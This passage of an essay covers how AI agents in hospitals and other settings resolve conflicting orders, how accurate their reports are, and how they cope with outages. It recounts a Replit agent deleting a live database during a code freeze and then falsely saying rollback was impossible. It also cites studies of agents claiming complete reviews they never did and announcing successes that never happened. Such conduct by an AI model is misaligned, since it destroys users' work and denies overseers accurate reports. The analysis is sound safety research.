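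This training is better suited to security than to a hospital ward. Wallace and colleagues assumed that the model should ignore any instruction it found while using a tool, but the doctor's order and the pharmacist's note both reach the agent through a tool that reads the chart. The developer can tell the agent to obey orders in the chart, but then the order and the note have equal rank. And a model that responds as if it had never seen the overridden instruction will not tell the nurse that the pharmacist objected.

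### How well the ranking holds

Recent models do well when instructions have only two ranks. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. On average, the models followed the system message over a conflicting user request 84.6 percent of the time and ignored instructions planted in tool output 69.6 percent of the time. GPT-5.4 scored 98.3 and 97.2 percent. Models obeyed a ban on one tool 90 percent of the time but a ban on all tools only 53 percent of the time, so telling an agent to do nothing for now may not work reliably.

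Models score much lower when instructions have many ranks. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 853 tasks with up to 12 numbered ranks. A coding task might contain several contradictory rules about indentation, and the model had to follow the one with the highest rank. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing 42.7 percent of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 passed 39.4 percent.

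Those scores make the models look worse than they are at any single choice, because one mistake fails the whole task. The coding tasks had six winning rules on average. A model that followed each of them 87 percent of the time, independently, would pass only

0.87⁶ ≈ 0.43

or 43 percent. The models' sensitivity to notation is harder to excuse. When Zhang and colleagues expressed the same ranks in a different format, with the larger number winning instead of the smaller, GPT-5.4's score on the coding tasks fell by 8.4 points. More reasoning helped a good deal, raising GPT-5.4 from 15.5 to 60.9 percent on those tasks.

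*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated workplace, where employees with authority levels from 1 to 10 all gave instructions to one agent. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out instructions with 94.2 percent accuracy when they were compatible and 86.8 percent when they conflicted. Most of the 26 models tested showed a similar drop.

### Two operators of equal rank

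Ranking instructions by source cannot help when both come from the same kind of source, as when two controllers type to the same agent and both are users. Yang and colleagues had to put everyone's messages into a single user role, with names attached, because the interfaces they tested had no separate roles for different people.

OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives every instruction a level of authority. Within a level, according to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, explicit instructions take precedence over implicit ones, and then later instructions over earlier ones. Zhang and colleagues also favour the later instruction in a tie. That makes sense when one person changes her mind, but if the instructions come from two people, the second may not know what the first ordered, and might have agreed with it if they had known.

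Models don't apply even this tie-break consistently. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 14 open models on conflicting instructions and varied only how the text was delivered. Most models ran both with and without a reasoning step, for a total of 26 setups. When two instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72 to 95 percent of the replies that followed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, the later one won in 16 of the 26 setups. So whether the agent on the ward gives the potassium could depend on whether the hospital's software sends the chart notes in one message or several.

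In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 26 setups followed a policy less often when it came first in the system message than when the same words came first in a labelled user message, even though the system message ranks higher. Part of the reason may be that the system message also holds the tool descriptions. Laddha and colleagues could not separate the effect of those descriptions from the effect of rank.

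The models also rarely mentioned the conflict. In every setup, at most 2.9 percent of the replies that followed one of the conflicting instructions warned of a conflict or hedged. That figure comes from a keyword search, which could have missed unusual wording. The instructions were mostly single lines written for the test, and the test did not include the largest commercial models, which may behave differently.

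### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, an airliner's crew received opposite instructions from an air traffic controller and the aircraft's collision warning system, and 71 people died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigation agency, the BFU, reconstructs the events to the second. A Tupolev TU154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 with two pilots was carrying cargo to Brussels. Both were flying at 36,000 feet under Zurich air traffic control. Each had TCAS, a system that warns pilots of nearby aircraft and tells them to climb or descend if a collision threatens.

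| Time (UTC) | Order to the Tupolev | Order to the Boeing |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | Controller: descend quickly | None |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: climb | TCAS: descend |
| 21:35:03 | Controller: descend quickly | None |
| 21:35:10 | None | TCAS: descend faster |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: climb faster | None |

The controller's first order to descend took almost eight seconds to transmit, and the Tupolev's pilot was already pushing the nose down when TCAS told him to climb. The copilot pointed out the warning. An instructor supervising the pilot replied, "He is guiding us down." The pilot briefly pulled back on the controls, but the controller repeated his order a second later and the pilot pushed forward again. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and also descended. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32, 36 seconds after the orders first conflicted.

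Authority was also unclear in the Tupolev's cockpit. The airline's documents named the pilot as commander, but the aviation ministry's named the instructor, and BFU considered the instructor to be in command. The copilot who drew attention to the warning had no official function on that flight. The controller had the authority to direct both aircraft, but he told the Tupolev's crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left.

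The BFU blamed the controller's late reaction and the crew's descent against the TCAS warning. It also blamed the rules on using TCAS, which it called "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that national regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the international rules differently.

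Following the latest order would not have saved the Tupolev. Its crew would have descended, climbed after seven seconds, descended again after another seven, and climbed once more with eight seconds left. The two TCAS orders were safe together because they would have sent one aircraft up and the other down. The controller's order might also have worked, with less margin, if the Boeing had stayed level. The danger came from one crew following TCAS while the other followed the controller, so having both crews apply the same rule mattered more than which source took precedence.

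The same conflict arose again near Bern in June 2011. According to a summary of the Swiss investigators' report that Squawk7777 (2013) copied to a pilots' forum, one crew followed TCAS at first, then obeyed the controller instead. The two aircraft came within 50 feet of each other vertically and 0.6 nautical miles horizontally.

### One commander at a time

Emergency services try to prevent such conflicts through unity of command, the principle that each person takes orders from only one supervisor. If the police want a fire crew to move, they ask the crew's commander. When several agencies share responsibility for an incident, their commanders can form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives before anyone issues orders.

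An agent could work the same way if each task had one named operator and everyone else sent requests through that person. In the chemical leak, the fire and police commanders would agree on the evacuation message before either contacted the agent. This would remove many conflicts between people of equal rank, but it would take time to arrange and make the named operator a bottleneck.

Unity of command would not have resolved the conflict over Überlingen, because a single controller was already directing both aircraft. The opposite order came from a machine that had better information but was outside the chain of command. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that agents, too, now receive input from live data feeds and sensors, which the original ranking of system, user and tool did not provide for. Unity of command therefore needs an exception for immediate danger,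 which people have to agree on in advance.

### A precedence rule for an agent

An agent should check that instructions conflict before it applies any rule for choosing between them. The prompts in *Harness-MU* (2026), a system for agents with several users, tell the model to follow a lower-ranked user's request if it is compatible with a higher-ranked user's, and to defer it otherwise. They also give each user's authority as a policy that the model must not change.

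If the conflict is real, the agent can go through four tests in order and stop at the first one that settles it. Here they are applied to the potassium dose, supposing that the doctor wrote "continue" at 09:00 and the pharmacist wrote "hold" at 16:30:

| Test | Rule | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Drop any instruction from someone who may not make this decision | Doctors may order the drug and pharmacists may hold it, so both stand |
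| Scope | Prefer a specific exception to a general rule, if its author may make exceptions | Both concern the same drug for the same patient |
| Time of issue | Prefer the newer instruction, if its author holds the same role or knew of the older one | The roles differ, and the note doesn't mention the doctor's order |
| Reversibility | Ask both people, and meanwhile choose the option that is easier to undo | Keep the drawer closed, because staff can give a late dose but cannot take one back |

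Authority here means permission to make a particular decision. Seniority is a poor substitute for it, and Yang and colleagues warn that building seniority into an agent could reinforce imbalances of power. They want authority to come from an explicit policy that people can audit and contest. An instruction's time of issue is when the person gave it, which may be well before the agent received it.

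The agent should use live data at every step to check what an instruction assumes. If a sensor shows that a line is still earthed, the agent should not energise it, whoever gave the order. The sensor may be faulty, so the agent should report the reading and ask how to proceed. A reading can justify stopping, but it does not authorise the agent to do something nobody ordered.

The last test assumes that waiting does little harm, which isn't always so. If *w* is the added risk of serious injury for each minute of delay, *t* the minutes until someone answers, *p* the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, and *H* the risk of serious injury if it is, then the agent should wait if

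*w* × *t* < *p* × *H*

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that giving the potassium is wrong, a wrong dose seriously injures one patient in ten, and each minute of delay adds 0.01 percentage points to the risk of serious injury. Giving the potassium now then carries a 3 percent risk, and waiting would take 300 minutes to reach the same risk, so the agent should keep the drawer closed and page both people.

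Suppose the pharmacist wrote "hold" because of a high reading, but a new blood test shows dangerously low potassium and the heart monitor shows abnormal beats. The chance that a dose is wrong falls to 5 percent, and each minute of delay adds 0.5 points of risk. The limit is then one minute, and keeping the drawer closed is no longer the safe state. The agent should call the emergency team at once and show them the new result and both notes. If the hospital has approved this in advance, the agent should also unlock the drawer for the nurse at the bedside, who can decide whether to give the dose.

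These numbers are invented, and nobody could estimate real ones in the middle of a drug round. The formula also assumes that whoever answers will be right. It is mainly useful in planning, when doctors and pharmacists can set a time limit for each kind of drug and decide what happens when that limit expires. For two aircraft 36 seconds apart, the limit is effectively zero and neither option is easy to undo, so the order of precedence has to be fixed before takeoff.

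### Who finds out about the conflict

When an agent only gives advice, a person chooses which instruction to follow, but they can do so only if they know the instructions conflict. The low rate of warnings in the test by Laddha and colleagues is therefore a serious problem for the advice-only view. Showing the original orders beside the recommendation would help if staff have time to read them.

Limiting what the agent can do suits the authority test best, because software outside the model can look up who may make which decision. A pharmacist's hold could lock the drawer, so the agent would never have to choose between the hold and the doctor's order. Giving the model a ranked list and trusting it to comply would be much less reliable. In every setup that Laddha and colleagues tested, even a ranking with only two levels held in fewer than 95 percent of usable replies. Software can't easily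 judge scope, though, because recognizing that one note is an exception to another may take medical knowledge.

The best argument for agent-first systems is that, when waiting is harmful, an agent can compare the orders and call the right people within seconds. A wrong choice also does the most damage in these cases. An agent that acts first needs to recognise a tie between orders that it has no authority to break, and models that pick one order without comment give little sign of recognising this.

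Comparing pairs of simulated cases would show whether an agent follows a precedence rule or just responds to the order of the text. In some pairs, the conflict, the people and the times of issue would be the same, but the notes would arrive in a different order or in separate messages. The agent's choice should stay the same in these pairs. Other pairs would keep the text the same but change who had authority or how harmful it was to wait, which should change the agent's choice. Testers would also count how often the agent told someone about the conflict.

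Hospital staff and agents would work through the same cases. Some agents would have the authority table only in their instructions, while others would have it enforced by software. If agents with only the written table chose correctly and reported conflicts as reliably as staff, they could handle these conflicts without waiting for approval. If agents matched staff only when software enforced the table, that would support letting them take limited action. If agents kept leaving the overruled instruction out of their reports, even an agent that only gave advice would be unsafe unless staff could see the original orders.

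## Can people rely on an agent's account of events?

A nurse who comes on duty in the evening learns about the agent's afternoon mostly from what the agent wrote. If its handover leaves out the pharmacist's "hold", or lists a dose that nobody gave, she has little reason to look further. An account is false in this sense if it invents, omits or misstates something that matters, whether or not anyone would call it a lie. These made-up entries for one patient show the main types:

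| Error | What happened | What the agent wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | Nobody examined the patient's abdomen | "Abdomen soft, no masses" |
| Omission | The patient mentioned fainting at home | Nothing |
| Wrong certainty | The doctor suspected a kidney injury and ordered a test | "Acute kidney injury" |
| False completion | The agent sent a command that timed out | "Potassium given, 18:05" |

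### How the errors arise

A language model writes by predicting which words are likely to come next, so the facts it invents usually fit the context. In *Performance of Open-Source Large Language Models in Psychiatry* (2025), a model picked out clinical clues from notes of psychiatric interviews. It sometimes added plausible clues that were not in the notes, such as disturbed sleep in a patient with depression. A reader is unlikely to question that entry, because many depressed patients sleep badly.

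Shortening an account is a common cause of false certainty. Words such as "possibly" and "if" are easily dropped, and losing them can change what the reader should do. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) lists an AI-drafted note that said to take a medicine for one month, although the doctor had set a condition for continuing it.

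Every summary leaves things out, so an omission is an error only if the reader needed the missing fact. The model has to guess what the reader will need, as it does when it summarises its own record and drops a standing instruction. A model may falsely report that a task is complete in much the same way that it invents facts. A request and a series of commands are usually followed by a statement that the job is done, and the model can write that statement even if the last command failed.

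Fluent writing hides omissions better than it hides other errors. Someone who was present may notice an invented sentence, but a missing fact leaves no visible gap because the model joins what remains into a smooth paragraph. A hurried doctor's rough notes may have blank boxes and half-finished lines that prompt a question. With a polished summary, the reader has to go back to the source to find what was left out, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

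Checking an account for omissions takes considerably more work than checking it for inventions. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) had doctors check AI-written notes against consultation transcripts. The doctors read 12,999 sentences of notes to look for inventions and 49,590 sentences of transcript to look for omissions.

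### AI-written notes in hospitals

Asgari and colleagues ran 18 experiments with OpenAI's GPT-4, each using 25 transcripts of primary-care consultations and a different prompt or procedure. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

The doctors found inventions in 191 note sentences (1.47 percent) and found that the notes had omitted 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45 percent). Asgari and colleagues stress that inventions were more likely to be major, with 44 percent rated major against 17 percent of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that major omissions outnumbered major inventions by 286 to 84, more than three to one. That ratio may exaggerate the difference somewhat, because one missing fact can account for several transcript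 sentences.

These rates are averages over good and bad procedures. One experiment produced 54 of the 191 inventions, even though its method, extracting a list of facts and then writing the note from it, might seem likely to improve accuracy. The best procedures produced one or two major inventions across 25 notes. Asgari and colleagues work at Tortus AI, a London company, and started from the prompts in its product, so they had an interest in showing that better prompts solve the problem.

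Taylor and colleagues studied the use of an AI scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note, in real clinic visits at the University of California, Davis. Over two months in 2024, 31 physicians used the scribe and rated 356 of its 7,545 drafts, usually on the same day. They reported omissions in 18 percent of the rated drafts, invented content in 11.5 percent, and real remarks that the software had misattributed or included by mistake in 9.3 percent. In 5.3 percent, the physician judged that at least one error would pose a serious or imminent risk of harm if left in the note. One draft wrongly recorded that the patient had diabetes.

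These physicians had volunteered to try the software and were checking notes on their own visits. They were well placed to notice invented details, but they could overlook a missing detail if they had forgotten it themselves. Physicians are also supposed to correct the drafts, yet they left 14.9 percent of the 960 drafts with editing data unchanged. If those drafts had serious errors as often as the rated ones, about 0.8 percent of all notes, or around 60 of the 7,545, would have entered the record unedited and with a serious error. The true number could be lower, because physicians may leave a draft alone when it is good, or higher, because they can edit a draft and still miss a serious error.

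The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that all 20 AI scribe systems the province had approved for its doctors had made mistakes. Each supplier had processed the same two recordings of simulated visits, and medical evaluators had reviewed the notes. Nine systems invented information, including blood tests and referrals that nobody had mentioned. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.

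These figures count systems that failed at least once, so they don't show how often a typical note is wrong. The buyer's scoring is more troubling, because accuracy made up 4 percent of a bidder's possible score, while the bidder's presence in Ontario made up 30 percent, and a bidder could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. The suppliers also produced their notes offline, so they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result, although they signed a statement that they had not edited the notes.

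Will Falk, a consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected in Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that the test was several years old and that newer systems are better. Newer systems may well be better, but the approved list based on the test only took effect in April 2025, and doctors were buying from it. The auditor recommended that scribes require doctors to confirm they have reviewed each note. In England, the National Health Service had already told its organisations in April 2025 to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

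### Are clinicians' own notes any better?

Doctors make these mistakes too, and in some comparisons AI does about as well. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini et al., 2026) compared 292 pairs of summaries from a Dutch hospital. In each pair, a physician wrote one summary and GPT-4o wrote the other from the patient's notes, without any editing. Two clinicians rated both without knowing which was which. The median total score was 14 out of 15 for each kind, and the ratings for correctness did not differ significantly.

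The AI summaries scored lower than the physicians' on completeness and higher on conciseness. The totals were level because the scale gave both qualities equal weight. That makes sense for judging prose but less so for judging safety, because being concise doesn't make up for leaving out a drug allergy. Both reviewers said they would trust 95.5 percent of the physicians' summaries in routine care, and 85.3 percent of the AI's.

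*Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (2026) compared ward-round records for patients with acute poisoning. Physicians averaged 1.38 errors per record and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 averaged 2.31. Most of that gap, more than four-fifths, also came from omissions. Physicians invented things about as often as the model did (0.28 times per record against 0.24).

The pattern isn't universal. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation* (2026), reviewers at a Japanese hospital found 19 inventions, ten of them major, and only one omission. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* (2026) cites published rates of invention from 1.47 to 61.6 percent. The range is probably so wide partly because some researchers count sentences and others count whole documents. The paper also cites a review of 30 studies of medical summaries, only one of which analysed the risks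 to patients. A hospital therefore has to measure its own system's errors on its own notes, and its staff's errors in the same way.

### Small rates over many sentences

An error rate per sentence sounds safer than it is, because people read whole summaries. If each sentence has a chance *p* of being wrong, and errors are independent, the chance that a text of *n* sentences contains at least one is

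P(at least one error) = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At 1.5 percent per sentence, a 20-sentence summary contains an error 26 percent of the time, because 1 − 0.985²⁰ is 0.26. The second rate in this table, 0.65 percent, is the share of sentences with a major invention in the experiments by Asgari and colleagues:

| What the nurse reads | Sentences | At least one invention (1.5%) | At least one major invention (0.65%) |
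|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of one patient | 20 | 26% | 12% |
| Handover for eight patients | 160 | 91% | 65% |
| Handover for a ward of 30 | 600 | over 99% | 98% |

Errors aren't independent. A model that gets a drug's name wrong may repeat the mistake in three places, and a difficult consultation produces more mistakes than an easy one. This clustering leaves more summaries free of errors than independent errors would, and the other summaries have more errors each.

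The notes that Asgari and colleagues checked averaged 29 sentences, so the formula predicts at least one invention in about 35 percent of the notes. The physicians at Davis reported inventions in only 11.5 percent of drafts. Some of the difference could be because inventions cluster in the same notes, or because Davis used a better product. The Davis physicians, who worked partly from memory, may also have missed some inventions that sentence-by-sentence checking would have caught.

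### Summaries of emergency calls

None of these studies tested emergency calls, so their error rates should not be applied to a dispatch centre. A clinic visit is quiet, and the doctor can correct the note before anyone acts on it. An emergency caller may be shouting over traffic, and a dispatcher may read the summary during the call. Software like Prepared's transcribes, translates and summarises such calls, and a mistake at one step passes into the next.

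Work on other records suggests some things to test for. The psychiatric study ran the same interview notes through its model in Korean and in English translation. The study could not verify 30.2 percent of the clues from the Korean notes and 13.4 percent of those from the English ones. Some errors came from translation, as when the model turned "mother" into "grandmother". The model was open-source and the task invited guesswork, so those percentages are a poor guide to how a commercial call system would perform. But a call system that confused two relatives could send a crew looking for the wrong patient.

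Abbreviations are another source of error. In *End-to-End Pipeline Integrating Local Small Language Models and Machine Learning* (2026), software extracting data from stroke records had trouble with "CA", which could mean cancer or cardiac arrest. Misstating an emergency caller's certainty may matter even more. If a caller says "I think he's stopped breathing" and the summary reads "breathing difficulty", the centre may not send help urgently enough.

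*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (2024) covers a related task, writing the notes that emergency physicians use to hand over patients. Reviewers rated the AI's notes 4.06 out of 5 for patient safety and the physicians' notes 4.50. The models are now old, so the result is better evidence that such a comparison is feasible than of what current systems can do. A dispatch centre could use its archived recordings to compare an agent's entries with its call-takers' own in the same way.

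### The Replit database

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database and then gave him false information about whether he could recover it. The customer, SaaStr founder Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

Tom's Hardware reports that Lemkin had already complained of lies and made-up data. On the ninth day of his project, he found that the agent had deleted the database during a "code and action freeze". He then asked about rolling it back to an earlier version. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that Replit had said this was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He added, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

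Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. The difference matters little to someone trying to restore a service. The deletion had already happened, but the loss could have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the false answer and stopped trying. He learned it was false by going directly to the recovery system.

The details come mainly from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". His remedies were to separate test databases from live ones automatically, improve rollbacks and add a mode in which the agent can only plan. These are worthwhile because they limit what an agent can destroy, but they would not make its reports more accurate.

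### How often agents claim work they have not done

One case can't show how common such reports are. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured how often they occur by asking agents to review sets of files, such as a company's billing software or a team's backlog of tasks. They ran 12 recent models on up to five such jobs, 20 times each. Every set of files fitted into the models' context windows, and nothing stopped the agents from reading all of it. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review.

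Software checked the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened, counting a file if the record held a single distinctive line from it. Even by this generous test, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of the 1,140 runs. The report was misleading in 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, because it either claimed a complete review (52.8 percent) or didn't mention the gap (27.5 percent). The share of incomplete runs with misleading reports was 59 percent for Claude Opus 5, the lowest of any model, and 96 percent for GPT-5.6-luna. Across all runs, the report would have misled a reader 55 percent of the time.

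Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, which shows what readers lost by believing these reports:

| Agent's coverage and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 77% |
| Missed files and didn't mention it | 42% |
| Missed files and claimed a complete review | 58% |

Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their readers knew that the job was unfinished and could send someone to finish it. Even the agents in the top row, which truthfully said they had opened every file, missed a third of the defects.

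Splitting the work among several agents increased the number of files opened but didn't make the reports more honest. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate, 83 to 100 percent of the reports on reviews that remained incomplete didn't disclose the gap. Smyth and colleagues suspect that training is responsible, though they did not test this. A grader who sees only the final report may reward a convincing one as highly as finished work, and may mark down one that admits a gap. The researchers also warn against applying their rates to other tasks, since they designed the jobs to be demanding and easier sets of files did not reliably produce the problem. However, an agent that has to read 40 clinical notes before writing a handover has a similar job.

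Agents also give false reports outside experiments. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. Of the episodes in which an agent went against the developer's wishes, 22.58 percent were inaccurate reports of its own work.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared agents' claims about database changes with the database's actual contents, using 9,876 runs of simulated customer-service requests. An airline agent, for example, might announce a $686 refund that the database did not contain. False claims of success made up 45 percent of the failures on airline tasks and 48 percent on retail tasks. To someone relying on an agent's report, the share of success claims that were false matters more. That share was lower because most runs succeeded. It was about 11 or 12 percent on these tasks, if every successful run also ended with a claim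 of success.

False claims made up only 3 percent of failures on telecom tasks. In these tasks, the simulated customer could also check and change the state of the system, for example on a phone, while in the others only the agent could. Advani treats this as an observation rather than proof that independent checks prevent false claims, because only one set of tasks gave the customer this access, and it also differed from the others in other ways.

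Other models did badly when asked to read the transcript and judge whether the agent had succeeded. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none of the five models scored above 0.65 at telling false successes from real ones, even with a full description of the task. Confident closing language misled them. Smyth and colleagues also used a model as a judge, but they gave it a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened, so it didn't have to rely on the agent's account.

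### Links, fields and confirmation

Software can link each statement in a summary to the passage it came from, so that a nurse who clicks on "potassium 3.1" sees the laboratory report and its time. An invented fact has either no link or a link to text that doesn't support it. The links make a statement quick to check, but someone still has to suspect a problem and click. They also don't show what the summary left out, and a summary with a source for every sentence may look more complete than it is.

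Software can do some of the comparing. In the stroke study, a measure of text similarity flagged 93 records, and clinicians found errors in 62.4 percent of them. They also found errors in 3.8 percent of a random sample of records that no check had flagged. At that rate, about 40 of all the unflagged records would contain errors, compared with 69 of the records flagged by either of two automatic checks. Such flags can direct a reviewer's attention, but unflagged records still need some checking.

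Required fields make missing information visible. If a form has a required line for allergies, the agent has to write something there, and "not recorded" prompts the nurse to ask. Asgari and colleagues reduced major omissions from 61 to none over 25 notes by revising the instructions for a structured form. The new instructions spelled out what to record, including drug allergies, quantities and symptoms the patient did not have. Both versions told the model to write "not mentioned" in empty fields, so that rule can't explain the improvement. The result is better evidence for listing the necessary facts than for required fields alone.

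An empty field can also lead the model to invent an entry. "No masses found", one of the inventions in the Ontario test, is the kind of phrase that belongs in an examination box. Each field should therefore accept "not recorded" without penalty and require a source for any other entry. Forms also cover only what their designers expected. A patient's remark about fainting at home may have no field, so staff also need access to the recording or the original notes.

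For completed work, the best remedy is to have software write the record instead of the model. The cabinet's software can use separate terms for a command sent, a drawer opened, and a dose that a nurse has confirmed giving. The 18:05 entry would then read "command sent, no reply, drawer status unknown". The agent could add an explanation but not change the status. The same approach would have helped in 2003, when FirstEnergy's IT staff took a list of running processes as proof that the alarms worked. Confirmation has to come from the result that matters, which in that case was an alarm appearing on an operator's screen.

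The same approach works for reading. Software can list which of a patient's notes the agent opened and print "31 of 40 notes opened" at the top of the handover. Smyth and colleagues caught their agents in much the same way. The count doesn't prove that the agent understood the 31 notes, but it prevents the agent from claiming to have read all 40.

### How much each view depends on the account

Restricting an agent to advice still relies on its account, more than supporters of the restriction tend to admit. The agent can't open the cabinet, but its summary determines which facts the nurse has in mind when she does, and the studies suggest that missing facts are the most likely fault. Keeping a person in charge protects patients only if that person also sees the source, or a form that shows what is missing.

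Approval gates have the same weakness. Limited action has an advantage after approval because the software that enforces the limits already handles every command and can record what took effect.

Agent-first systems produce the most accounts that nobody reads. Tane's agent would close false alarms by itself and record why, and a false reason would look the same as a true one. When the agent calls for help, the engineer starts from its description of the evidence, which may include tests it never ran. Having an independent program confirm each repair would remove much of this danger for software, where the result is easy to measure. Checking is harder on a hospital ward, where no sensor can confirm that a nurse explained a drug's side effects to the patient.

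A trial could measure how much the remedies help. Before it began, clinicians would use the complete records of simulated shifts to agree which facts the next shift had to know. Agents and staff would each write handovers from the same records, and some commands would fail without an error message. Other clinicians would then make treatment decisions from the handovers without knowing who had written them. Because an error in a sentence nobody uses does no harm, testers would count only the wrong decisions that resulted from an invented fact, an omission, a possibility stated as a certainty, or an unfinished task reported as done.

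The agents' handovers would come in three versions: plain text, text with source links and required fields, and the same text with completion entries written by the affected systems. If the plain version led to no more dangerous decisions than the staff's own handovers, there would be much less reason to worry about false accounts, and agents could do much more of the reporting. If only the third version matched the staff, hospitals could use agents where a system can confirm the work, which favours letting agents take limited actions. If even that version did worse because of omissions, nurses would have to keep reading the original notes, and an agent that only gave advice would save them less time than its sellers promise. The trial would need about 300 handovers with no dangerous decisions to show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent lead to one.

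## What should an agent do when data, networks or the model are degraded?

Stale data, lost instructions, conflicting orders and false accounts can do harm even when every system is working normally. In a degraded period, an agent must also cope with data feeds, networks, tools or a model that work only partly or unreliably. The agent may be unavailable because the network has failed or its provider, the company that runs the model, has an outage. The model may have become worse without anyone noticing. Or the agent may be running well but with only part of the information it needs.

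### Provider outages and backup models

Ookla, which tracks internet service performance, counts the days when people in the United States report unusually many problems with a service. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), the leading AI services had 6 major disruption days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51, Google's Gemini for 7, Microsoft Copilot for 3 and ChatGPT for 2. These add up to 51, so Ookla seems to count a date twice if two services fail on it.

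The rise probably exaggerates the decline in reliability. A day qualifies when reports exceed ten times the service's daily median, as IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* explains. Claude had almost no reports in early 2025, according to ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows*. If the median covers the whole study period, those quiet months lower the threshold, and a service that has since gained many users can cross it with a fairly minor fault. Even without Claude, the count at least doubled, from 6 or fewer to 12. But the reports don't measure how long an outage lasted, and most presumably come from app users rather than hospitals with their own contracts.

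One precaution is to contract with a second provider. If each provider is unavailable 1 percent of the time and their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01 percent of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a shared cause, the time when both are down rises to about nine and a half hours a year.

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all had service problems on the morning of 3 September 2026. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic reported errors at 6:23 Pacific time, OpenAI's problems began at about 7:43, and xAI was the last to report a fix, at 10:05. SpaceX, which rents computing capacity to Anthropic, said that an outage at its Memphis data centre had affected xAI's Grok and apologised to its "compute partners". OpenAI blamed a "routing error", while some users guessed that people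 leaving Claude and Grok had overloaded ChatGPT.

Nobody has established a common cause, but either suspected link would make a second provider a less reliable backup for a hospital. Two companies may depend on the same building, and thousands of other customers may switch to the same backup at the same moment.

A second provider also means a second model, and Chen found that models differ widely in how often they break a standing instruction after compaction. A hospital that tested its ward agent with one model and then switched to another would be running an untested agent. The backup model would also start from the first model's summary of the record, which may not suit it.

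A weaker model can still be better than none. It can look up telephone numbers or draft a handover for a nurse to check. The hospital can avoid the worst risks by testing the backup on the same cases as the main model and giving it only the permissions that its results justify, even if those never include access to the drug cabinet.

### A model that gets worse without notice

A hospital's AI model can perform worse even if the hospital hasn't switched models. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the equipment and software running its Claude models that degraded their responses in August and September 2025, although the models themselves had not changed.

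On 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for a much longer context window, where they got poorer answers. At first this affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. A routine change on 29 August to how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on 31 August.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on other servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an English answer. Code released that week also triggered a fault in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip. The fault sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

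The compiler fault is more worrying for a hospital than a stray Thai word in a handover, which would be noticeable. The fault makes the model write a less probable word in place of the best one. If the best word is "hold", the sentence may read just as well without it.

The first fault also affected conversations unevenly, which the averages don't show. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation were likely to go there too. One agent could have received poor answers for much of a twelve-hour shift while the agent on the next ward was unaffected.

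Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could examine, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different systems. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic told users in a notice headed *Model output quality* (2025) that it had identified the causes. Outsiders can't check its claim that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. But a company has little reason to invent such an unflattering account, which shows that a provider acting in good faith can run a degraded model for weeks.

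A drug cabinet that enforces its own rules will still do so if the model gets worse, but it doesn't help when a recommendation or handover becomes slightly worse.

### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

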